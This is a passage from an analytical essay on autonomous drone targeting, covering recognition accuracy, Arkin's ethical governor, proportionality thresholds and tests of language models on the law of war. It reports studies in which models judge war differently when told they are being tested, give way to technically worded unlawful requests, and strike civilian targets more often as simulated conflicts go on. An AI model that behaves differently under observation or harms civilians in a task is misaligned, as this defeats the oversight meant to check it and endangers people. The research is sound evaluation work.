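The figures of 95 and 1 per cent are assumptions; in practice, such figures come from tests. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined how much a good test result shows about recognition. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including an anti-aircraft gun and an army lorry. A modern network correctly identified the vehicle in 99.1 per cent of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a narrow strip of ground around the edge, and trained the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images had the same kind of ground around each vehicle, so the network could identify most of the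 vehicles from the ground alone.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, shows 40 models of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained a network on two simple settings, where it reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on images held back from training. On three more cluttered settings, its accuracy was 22.8 per cent. Accuracy there rose to 30.8 per cent when Shaya trained and tested the network with everything but the vehicle blanked out, so the background had caused some of the errors. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the cluttered settings, and in the simple ones it got more of its accuracy from the background.

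These figures do not apply directly to the drone, because separating air-defence vehicles from everything else is much easier than naming one of 40 models, and confusing one van with another would not matter. But the fall from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent shows that accuracy in one place may be a poor guide to accuracy in another. If most training pictures of missile launchers come from open fields and most pictures of lorries come from streets, a lorry parked in a field is at particular risk of being mistaken for a launcher.

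The radar's downward viewing angle also affects accuracy. Networks trained at a single angle were more than 80 per cent accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, because it left fewer images from the most useful angle.

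Shaya also tested reference sets that were complete for most vehicles but incomplete for a few. When no vehicle had images from the test angle, leaving a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When most vehicles had images from that angle, accuracy for the few without them fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network assigned most of their images to vehicles that had them. An army is likely to collect pictures of enemy launchers from every side but neglect local delivery lorries. If Shaya's pattern holds in that case, the software will tend to label those lorries as launchers.

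Ordinary cameras have similar weaknesses. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, tested models that link pictures to text and so can classify vehicles without special training. They collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered parts of them with simulated rain, snow, bars and other obstructions. One model identified 81.0 per cent of the clear pictures. When about 80 per cent of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points with vertical bars and by 60.2 with rain. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, while rain and snow break up every part of it.

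Van Woerden and colleagues report that training one of the weaker models on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent but reduced its robustness to snow from 54.0 to 36.0 per cent. They measure robustness as average accuracy across all amounts of snow divided by accuracy on clear pictures, so the model's average accuracy in snow was about 30 per cent before the training and 32 per cent after it. The training therefore left accuracy in snow almost unchanged but made the clear-weather result a much poorer guide to it, which is dangerous if the system is sold on that result.

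The largest models in the TNO study were the most robust, but a small drone has little capacity to run them. Ukrainian companies train small models that run on cheap chips, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found, however, that larger models were not consistently more robust in new surroundings. The ranking of the detectors also changed between familiar and new surroundings, so a buyer who compares products in familiar surroundings may choose the wrong one.

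Evidence from a real war is scarcer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a second TNO team, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), applied one classifier to 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The team was studying how to find a classifier's systematic errors, not trying to build the best classifier, so better ones surely exist. The spread is more informative than the level, because the same software, in the same war, was nearly twice as accurate in one video as in another. The team attributes the difference to video quality. Because nobody can test every possible image, the team wants to sort errors by cause, such as smoke or a snowy background, before a system goes into use.

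### Deception and damage

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately tries to deceive a vehicle's sensors. Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, and decoys mainly cause false alarms. A strike on a dummy launcher in an empty field wastes a weapon, but a strike on one beside a house also endangers anyone inside.

CSIS reports that recognition software in Ukraine can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Yet the same study lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the difficulties that have slowed the use of artificial intelligence. Both can be true, because a thermal camera may expose a dummy that looks convincing in daylight, and the enemy may then build better dummies. CSIS says the models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to keep up. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds that a vehicle's echo changes with its material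 and configuration as well as with camouflage. Real radar images also cost much more to collect than photographs, and simulated images can fill some gaps but differ from measured ones.

Someone can also alter what the camera records so that the network mislabels it, sometimes with changes that a person would hardly notice. Van Woerden and colleagues note that models of the kind they tested resist some changes in conditions better than older ones but still lose much of their accuracy when the alterations are deliberate. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an average over ordinary vehicles, so it does not predict what will happen with a vehicle that someone has prepared to cause a mistake.

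Damaged sensors can produce errors even when no enemy is trying to deceive the system. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists blur, noise and pixelation among the effects. A dead camera is easy to notice, but a camera with a scratched lens keeps supplying pictures, and the network keeps scoring them. Designers can add software that rejects pictures unlike those in the training data. According to the same study, however, it is often unrealistic to expect one threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures perfectly. A threshold strict enough to reject the pictures from the scratched lens would also reject many usable ones.

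### Results from drones with automatic final guidance

The best-documented battlefield results concern drones that steer themselves into a target after a pilot has chosen it. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so a successful strike could take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The range at which software recognised a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Nobody compared similar missions with and without it under controlled conditions. But jamming regularly cuts the link to piloted drones, so a large improvement is plausible even if the exact figures are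 unreliable.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the results of a more formal trial in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven passed, which required two hits. The ministry also says that successful strikes with this kind of guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a person still decides on each strike.

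Three attempts are a small sample, and a drone that hits its target half the time would have an even chance of passing this test. The trial also measured hits on a designated vehicle, which tests tracking and steering. A drone that picks its own target also needs a low false-alarm rate among civilian vehicles, which neither this trial nor the CSIS figures measure. A hit rate of 80 per cent benefits civilians only if the drone is aiming at the right vehicle, because a more accurate drone is also more likely to hit a bus it has mistaken for a target.

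### Civilian objects that match the profile

Software can correctly identify a vehicle's model without establishing whether the vehicle is military or civilian, because armies use the same models of lorry, van and pickup as farmers and builders do. A camera can show that a vehicle is a particular model of heavy lorry, but not always whether it carries missiles or grain. More training pictures will not solve this if a tarpaulin hides the cargo.

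Radio signals can be just as ambiguous. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source within their field of view and generally cannot distinguish military transmitters from civilian ones. If such a missile hits a civilian transmitter, the article argues, it has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the people who fired it into an area where both kinds were present. On this view, a weapon's reliability depends on the place, the conditions and the skill of the user, so it cannot be expressed as a single score.

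This is convincing for a missile whose rule fits into one sentence, because its user can foresee the mistake, but less so for a neural network. Shaya's experiments show that a network can score 99 per cent when the background alone is enough to get most of the answers right, and a soldier who doesn't know which cues the software relies on can't avoid the places where they mislead it. The article answers a similar worry by pointing out that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, yet can be highly reliable. That is true, but handlers learn to trust a dog by watching it in many situations, and tests of a classifier justify the same trust only in conditions like those of the tests.

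An attack can be unjustified even when the software recognises its target correctly, as a case from Ukraine shows. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and three civilians died. The news outlet Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian experts who had examined the wreckage. The drones carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contact with a pilot. The experts believe that an operator programmed the drones to fly to the station and that their software then chose the final target, such as a propane tank, from the types of object it had been trained to recognise. They say they found those types in the code.

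According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station, and its remains killed three people. The missing antenna suggests that no pilot was steering it by radio, and the code, if the experts have read it correctly, indicates that it could choose among objects. This evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and it is still considerably better than a video of a hit. The deaths do not show that the drone misidentified its target. If it was searching for propane tanks, a more accurate classifier would have made it more likely to find them, whether or not anyone had the right to attack a petrol station.

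## Situation assessment and the judgement that an attack is permitted

Before attacking a propane tank at a petrol station, an attacker must establish facts such as whether an army draws fuel there and who is standing at the pumps, and then judge whether the rules permit an attack in those circumstances. A drone that finds its own targets needs either software that can make this judgement or a commander who has made it in advance.

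### Facts that sensors can and cannot detect

The table begins with the facts that sensors detect best and ends with those they detect worst.

| Fact | What a sensor can pick up | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle's type | Shape, heat, radar signal | Whether it is a decoy |
| Civilians nearby | People in the open | People indoors, and people about to arrive |
| Wounds | A fall, a body lying still | Whether the person is hurt or taking cover |
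| Surrender | Raised hands, a dropped rifle | What the person intends |
| A building's current use | People and vehicles coming and going | What they do inside |
| A person's part in the fighting | Weapon, clothing, movements | What the person has been doing, and for whom |

A vehicle's type is usually visible, so better cameras and more training pictures help a system identify it. The facts lower in the table depend on people's intentions and past actions, and two people may look the same when only one of them is a lawful target. Under the ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities, a civilian who drives a lorry of ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. A drone that detects only the lorry and its crates cannot distinguish the two cases.

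Buildings are difficult for the same reason. If a camera shows soldiers walking into a clinic, they may have set up a command post there, or they may be patients. Treating wounded soldiers does not make a clinic a target.

Ross Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's argument that cameras, radars and heat sensors can reveal that something is human but not much else. Software can now often recognise rifles and uniforms, but sensors still reveal little about why a person is carrying a rifle. Human analysts struggle with this too. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people without knowing who they were, because their behaviour matched a pattern that officials linked to militants. Software could match such patterns faster, but a match would be no better evidence that a particular man is a fighter.

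The drone in the example must determine who is near the air-defence vehicle and whether the vehicle's crew are wounded or surrendering. Because air-defence vehicles are military objectives by nature, it doesn't have to establish anyone's role in the war.

### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Suppose the drone finds a missile launcher parked beside a clinic. To apply the rule of proportionality, someone has to compare deaths, injuries and damaged buildings with a military advantage such as a safer route for tomorrow's aircraft. These have no common unit, and there is no fixed rule for converting one into another.

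Armed forces often estimate collateral damage before a planned strike by combining the weapon's blast radius, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. The result is a rough number of civilian casualties. It usually leaves out indirect harm, such as the death of a patient a week later because a clinic lost its generator. The estimate also doesn't measure the military value of destroying the target or establish whether the harm would be excessive.

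Commanders have used civilian casualty estimates to decide who must approve a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an estimate of 35 civilian casualties could need approval from as high as the US Secretary of Defense. This cut-off referred hard cases to a senior official, but a strike below it could still be unlawful. Software that treated an estimate below the cut-off as permission to fire would therefore misapply a rule about who makes the decision.

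A commander could instead set a limit before launching the drone, such as no more than one expected civilian death per launcher destroyed. The drone could apply that limit, but the military value of a launcher changes. Destroying it matters much more if aircraft must fly past it tonight than if that flight has just been cancelled, and the drone's camera can't show the difference. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, warn that turning judgements that depend on context into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice. A limit of zero expected civilian deaths avoids most of the problem, because there are no deaths to weigh against the launcher's value, but it rules out many lawful attacks.

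### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the first full design for software that would judge whether an attack is permitted. The US Army Research Office partly funded the design. The researchers called the software an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. When other software proposes an attack, the governor can approve, change or block it before the weapon fires.

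The governor receives the proposed attack, intelligence from outside the vehicle, and the perception software's label for each object, with a measure of the label's certainty. It turns these into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility", and checks the statements against a list of constraints.

Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation. Some prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the laws of war. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire during a particular mission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, and one in the prototype required the drone to attack enemy convoys.

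If λ is the certainty that the target is what it seems, τ the minimum certainty for the mission, F₁, F₂ and so on the prohibitions that an attack would violate, and O₁, O₂ and so on the obligations that call for it, the governor lets an attack go forward only when:

λ ≥ τ, and not (F₁ or F₂ or …), and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

The governor permits an attack only when no prohibition applies and an obligation, meaning an order to fire, covers the target. Nobody can write a complete list of prohibitions or obligations. A missing prohibition can let a wrongful attack through, so requiring an order as well is a sensible safeguard, even though a missing obligation prevents an attack that might have been justified.

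The governor next chooses how to attack. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of deaths and damage. A table then limits collateral damage according to the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. It allows no damage for a 1, low damage for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4, and high for a 5. If the best option exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

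The governor uses this table to assess proportionality. Arkin's group stressed that its values were purely hypothetical. In real use, someone would have to set them before the mission, judging proportionality for whole classes of target without having seen the circumstances of a particular attack, such as the launcher beside the clinic.

Operators can override the governor, because each constraint has a setting that turns it on or off. Changing the stored laws of war requires a special two-key permission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" that the group built to advise people about their responsibility before a mission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. A person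 can use the override to correct the governor's mistakes or to authorise an attack that it correctly blocked.

### A launcher beside a clinic

Suppose the drone in the example carries this governor. It finds a launcher 30 metres from a clinic, with two people sitting in a parked car on the other side. The certainty is above the minimum, the launcher is inside the search area, and the orders require attacks on air-defence vehicles.

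The governor's response depends on how the rule about medical sites is worded. If the rule forbids attacks on anything near a clinic, the governor blocks the strike. If it forbids only damage to the clinic, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would leave the clinic intact.

Arkin's group demonstrated both approaches in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited attacks close to cultural landmarks. In the other, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor shifted the bomb's release point until neither building would be damaged, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi. The programmers had written the two rules differently, so being close to a protected place stopped only the first attack.

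If the best release point spares the clinic but gives each of the two people in the car a 30 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the software classes this as low damage, a governor using the more permissive rule allows the attack when the target is rated 2 or higher.

That estimate applies only if the vehicle is a launcher. With the classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, about 34 per cent of flagged vehicles are civilian. If each of those carries two people and a strike kills both, mistakes add 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 expected deaths per strike, for a total of 1.28. Only 66 per cent of strikes hit an air-defence vehicle, so over many strikes in similar surroundings, an average of 1.28 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.9, civilians would die for each air-defence vehicle destroyed. This is more than three times the governor's figure. Cutting the false-alarm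 rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the average to about 0.7.

The governor does not count these deaths because, once certainty about the target passes the minimum, the later steps treat the target as genuine. Lawyers usually regard a strike on the wrong vehicle as a failure to verify the target, not as collateral damage. But the commander can foresee both kinds of death and has reason to count both before launching the drone.

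### What the group tested, and later designs

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated aircraft with invented weapon data. They acknowledged that reliable target identification was a major assumption. If an enemy has surrendered or been wounded, the program sends friendly troops a request to take him prisoner, but another part of the system has to detect the surrender or wound. The demonstrations show that software can apply clear rules to facts it already has, which is easier than establishing those facts.

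*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon that would run many simulated situations before deciding whether to fire. The weapon would itself set how much weight to give to protecting its own side and to proportionality. Arkin left that weighting to whoever filled in the table, so this design gives the machine much more of the judgement. The paper's sample rules of engagement require a classifier to be at least 88 per cent accurate. In the example, a classifier could wrongly flag 120 civilian vehicles and still meet this requirement.

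*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into executable clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some kinds of attack, several designated officers would each have a separate software lock, and the weapon could fire only if every lock allowed it. Its detailed example is a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

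All these designs require someone to translate the law into software, and the clinic example shows that the wording of one rule can matter a great deal. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". A supplier that chose whether to write "near a clinic" or "damaging a clinic" into the rule would be making a legal decision for which the attacking state is responsible.

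### Can rules capture moral judgement?

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) thought it would be enough for a robot to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, without being truly ethical, although they added that this might be harder than it first appears.

Deciding whether an attack is permitted isn't simple. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser doubt that anyone could write moral rules that a person without moral education could apply correctly in every situation. For example, a rule that forbids attacks near clinics might need an exception for a launcher that is about to fire on a passenger plane, and then a further condition in case the launcher is a dummy. A person with good judgement notices when a rule doesn't fit the case, but applying a rule about when to make exceptions would require the same judgement.

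The problem is legal as well as moral, because applying words such as "excessive" and "feasible" requires judgement. Bellaby points out that international law mostly limits what soldiers may do and leaves them to judge the rest. A programmer who wanted to replace that judgement with rules would have to foresee every situation the weapon might meet.

One answer is that a machine does not need explicit rules. Nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a friend's face, yet neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples. A model might likewise learn to judge attacks from thousands of cases that experienced lawyers and commanders had assessed. If so, the objection would rule out a governor built from written rules but not every possible machine.

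Bellaby replies that a learned system makes a best guess in situations unlike its examples, and that its guesses become less reliable as the situations become less familiar. The examples are also a problem, because experts can disagree about whether three deaths were excessive, whereas a photograph either shows your friend or doesn't. A model trained on the experts' answers would learn their mistakes along with their good judgement. But military officers also learn from cases and fallible teachers, and we don't conclude that they can't judge. How well learned models judge is partly an empirical question.

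### Tests of language models on the law of war

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, including treaties and military manuals, without needing explicit rules. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces have already used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

These models answer most questions about the rules correctly. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, while guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent. In one question, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this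 answer by recognising the rule of proportionality, without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Most models also refuse openly unlawful requests. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models with 322 requests that would break rules of customary humanitarian law, such as how to disguise fighters as civilians. The models refused between 88.8 and 100 per cent of them, but more complex requests that used technical language or asked for code exposed weaknesses. Refusing an openly unlawful request requires much less judgement than assessing whether a launcher beside a clinic may be attacked, because the circumstances may make the attack unlawful even when the order is lawful.

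Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that kind of problem in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models to write a plan of action. Three language models graded the plans using checklists that specialists in military law had prepared for each legal issue. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the decisions that raised a legal issue, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied with more of them, so overlooking a constraint probably caused many of the violations.

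The results for small models matter most for a drone that has lost its radio link and must rely on its own computer. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster cut its legal compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to answer.

The best models also performed worse with poor information. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the facts in a scenario with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction, whereas a careful officer would have held back or asked for more information. Asking models to reason step by step raised legal compliance slightly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

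Three of the nine models also served as graders, so they helped to grade their own work. To check the grading, Li and colleagues compared five models with human experts on 27 scenarios. When the models used the experts' checklists, they agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average. When they relied on their own legal judgement, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent, and they judged 20 per cent of the lawful decisions to be unlawful. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models reached better verdicts with explicit rules than without them.

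Drinkall tested how language models behave over a series of decisions. In each of 90 simulated conflicts, a single model played six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its conflicts, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Average expected casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

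Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. Drinkall did not test people in the same simulation, and stronger models have since replaced the three tested. The rise over time is still a reason to test models on long missions, because a model that answers a single question well may behave differently after a dozen rounds of fighting.

Small changes in wording can affect the answers too. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) covers 12,800 judgements by 20 models about whether to start a war. One plain sentence suggesting that the model was being tested affected judgements across a broad range of models. The study did not cover decisions about single attacks, but its result makes it harder to trust any test that a model can recognise as one.

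*Poli-Bias* (2026) describes tests in which a model judges the same attack twice, with the two sides swapped the second time. In one example, a bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians. The model classified the attack as a severe violation whether Saudi Arabia or Yemen carried it out, but when Yemen was the attacker, the model's response began by questioning a factual premise of the scenario.

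Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing a model on its own reveals little about targeting in war. They want states to test the whole system, including the data, the operators and how fast they work. For the drone, such a test would have to start with camera images. Li and colleagues gave their models written descriptions, so someone had already done the difficult work of identifying who was in the building.

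### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby distinguishes between a machine that acts autonomously and one that has autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if it works without supervision within limits that people have set. To have autonomy, it would also have to examine its own principles and be able to reject them.

He argues that neither kind of machine should replace the human decision to use a weapon. A machine that only acts autonomously does not decide ethically, however complicated its software, because it carries out choices its makers and users built into it. A machine with real autonomy might conclude that its orders, or even its most basic principles, were wrong. Armed forces could not predict what it would do, so it would be too dangerous to use as a weapon.

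The argument about machines without autonomy correctly identifies who makes the ethical decision, but it does not show that every attack by such a machine is wrong. Bellaby accepts that these machines can carry out justified attacks. If a commander has good reason to attack any air-defence vehicle in an empty desert, no ethical question remains for the drone. The argument is much stronger for an attack beside the clinic, where nobody has considered the particular circumstances and the drone can only apply a general rule.

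A machine can also be unpredictable without being autonomous. The language models in these tests did not choose their own principles, yet their decisions changed with the length of the conflict or a single sentence in the instructions. An army that used such a model to approve attacks could get the unpredictability that Bellaby fears without the moral reflection that was supposed to come with it.

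Human soldiers can also reflect on their orders, and armies expect them to refuse unlawful ones. Bellaby uses the comparison to show what machines lack, but it also suggests a safer role for a machine whose judgement is hard to predict. Designers could let it block attacks but never start them, as with Arkin's governor. Its mistakes would then be wrongly blocked attacks, which can also lead to deaths.

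## The decision to fire and the standard it must meet

People can die when a weapon attacks wrongly or when a justified attack is blocked, so someone has to decide how much certainty about the target to require before a weapon fires. Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack if that certainty is below a minimum, but the people who use it must choose the minimum.

### The simplest threshold

Let b be the good of hitting a real target, c the harm of hitting a protected person or object, and p the probability that the target is real. Over many similar cases, firing brings an average good of p × b and an average harm of (1 − p) × c. Firing is worthwhile only if the good is larger than the harm:

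p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (b + c)

If striking a civilian vehicle is 20 times as bad as destroying an air-defence vehicle is good, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95.2 per cent. When the drone's classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, a flagged vehicle has a 66 per cent chance of being a real target, far below the threshold. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent raises the chance to 95.1 per cent, still just below it.

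| c ÷ b | Threshold | Fire at 66%? | Fire at 95.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 83.3% | No | Yes |
| 20 | 95.2% | No | No |
| 100 | 99.0% | No | No |

The near miss means little, because nobody can show that the right ratio is 20 rather than 19, and at 19 the better classifier passes. The formula is more useful for working out the ratio that an army's threshold for firing implies. An army that lets its drone strike every vehicle with a 66 per cent chance of being a target is treating a strike on a civilian vehicle as less than twice as bad as a correct strike is good, even if its commanders have never discussed that ratio.

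The threshold is hard to reach because targets are rare. The box contains 1 air-defence vehicle for every 49 civilian ones. A ratio of 20 requires odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of a real target, so the evidence has to improve the odds by a factor of 20 × 49 = 980. The ordinary classifier flags 95 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, so its flag improves the odds by a factor of 95. The better classifier's flag improves them by a factor of 950, which is still too little. If 18 of the 20 targets leave and civilian vehicles replace them, the required factor rises to 9,980.

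### Second looks, bystanders and uncertain benefits

The formula compares firing now with never firing, but a drone can often look again. A second sensor might correctly identify 80 per cent of real targets and mistake only 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, with mistakes that have different causes from the camera's. If a vehicle had a 66 per cent chance of being a target and this sensor also identifies it as one, the chance rises to about 97 per cent, which is high enough to permit firing.

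A second look can be worthwhile even when the probability is above the threshold. If c is 20 times b, firing at once on a vehicle that is 97 per cent likely to be a target brings an average net good of 0.97b − 0.03 × 20b = 0.37b. Firing only if the second sensor confirms the target brings 0.97 × 0.8b − 0.03 × 0.05 × 20b, or about 0.75b. Waiting therefore brings about twice as much net good if the vehicle stays, and it remains better unless about half of such vehicles would drive away in the meantime.

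Bystanders are in danger whether or not the target is real. If d is the expected harm to them, the threshold becomes (c + d) ÷ (b + c). The strike on the launcher near a clinic carried an expected 0.6 deaths in a parked car. If a civilian vehicle holds two people, a ratio of 20 means that each death counts 10 times as much as destroying a launcher, so d is 6b. The threshold is then 26 ÷ 21, or 124 per cent, so no amount of evidence could justify the strike.

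A commander who considers that strike proportionate must count one death as less than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, launchers. Two deaths then count as less than 3.3 launchers, and the threshold for firing at a vehicle standing alone falls to 77 per cent or lower. He might well accept the risk to the people in the parked car but refuse to fire at a lone vehicle with a 23 per cent chance of being civilian, because he thinks aiming at people is worse than endangering them as a side effect. The formula cannot reflect that difference because it gives every death the same weight.

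Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose an inequality of the same form for lawyers and commanders. They add that even a direct hit may not achieve the military result the attacker wants. If the enemy has an even chance of replacing the launcher before it matters, the expected good halves and the threshold rises from 95.2 to 97.6 per cent. They warn against applying their formulae mechanically, because nobody can quantify the value of an attack exactly. A person deciding whether to fire can follow that advice, but a programmer has to give an autonomous drone some fixed test.

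### The legal rule of doubt

The law of war contains no such ratio. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume it is not. Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects. Article 50 matters for the drone whatever the lorry's status, because there is a driver in the lorry.

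Read literally, these articles would forbid an attack if there were any doubt. States have never fought that way, and the diplomats who drafted the protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not specify how much doubt should rule out an attack. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), most lawyers accept that the presumption for persons binds all states and does not demand "absolute conviction", but they agree on little else.

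Britain applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt", and holds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Under the ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, an attacker should be as certain as is reasonably achievable, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013, the United States adopted a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt.

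The United States has not joined the protocol, and its military manual used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. The 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Department of Defense said the law would still let personnel act "at the speed of relevance". In another Lieber Institute post, a practitioner objected that lawyers would now have to advise commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it.

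A 66 per cent chance surely fails all of these tests, since one strike in three would hit a civilian vehicle. At 95.1 per cent the answer depends on the circumstances. A reasonable commander might fire on a launcher that seemed about to shoot down an aircraft, but wait for a better view of one that was parked. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to turn words like "substantial" into a setting before launch, when nobody has seen the vehicles it will apply to. An engineer who sets the minimum confidence score at 0.95 ensures a 95 per cent chance of a real target only if the classifier's scores match its success rate in that place and with that mix of traffic.

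### Rights and uncertain killing

The formula allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any harm. Deontologists reject this, holding that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. But if that prohibition were absolute and applied to any risk of killing an innocent person, c would be infinite and the threshold would be 100 per cent, so nobody could ever fire. If it applied only when the attacker was certain that the victim was innocent, it would hardly ever prevent a killing.

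One compromise is a fixed threshold, such as the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard of criminal trials. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers such a threshold for killing and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. One difficulty is that it doesn't limit the total number of mistakes. If every drone strike requires a 96 per cent chance that the target is legitimate, 1,000 strikes that just meet the standard will hit about 40 protected people or objects. Another is that it requires the same certainty whether the launcher being targeted threatens an empty drone or a passenger plane.

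Lazar sees more promise in fitting deontological ethics into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. For the drone, this could mean including the violation of a person's rights in c, along with the death itself, and allowing for the probability of that violation. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar also argues that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely it was that the victim was not liable to attack. On this view, a strike that kills a bus driver wrongs him more if the chance of a real target was 66 per cent than if it was 95.1 per cent.

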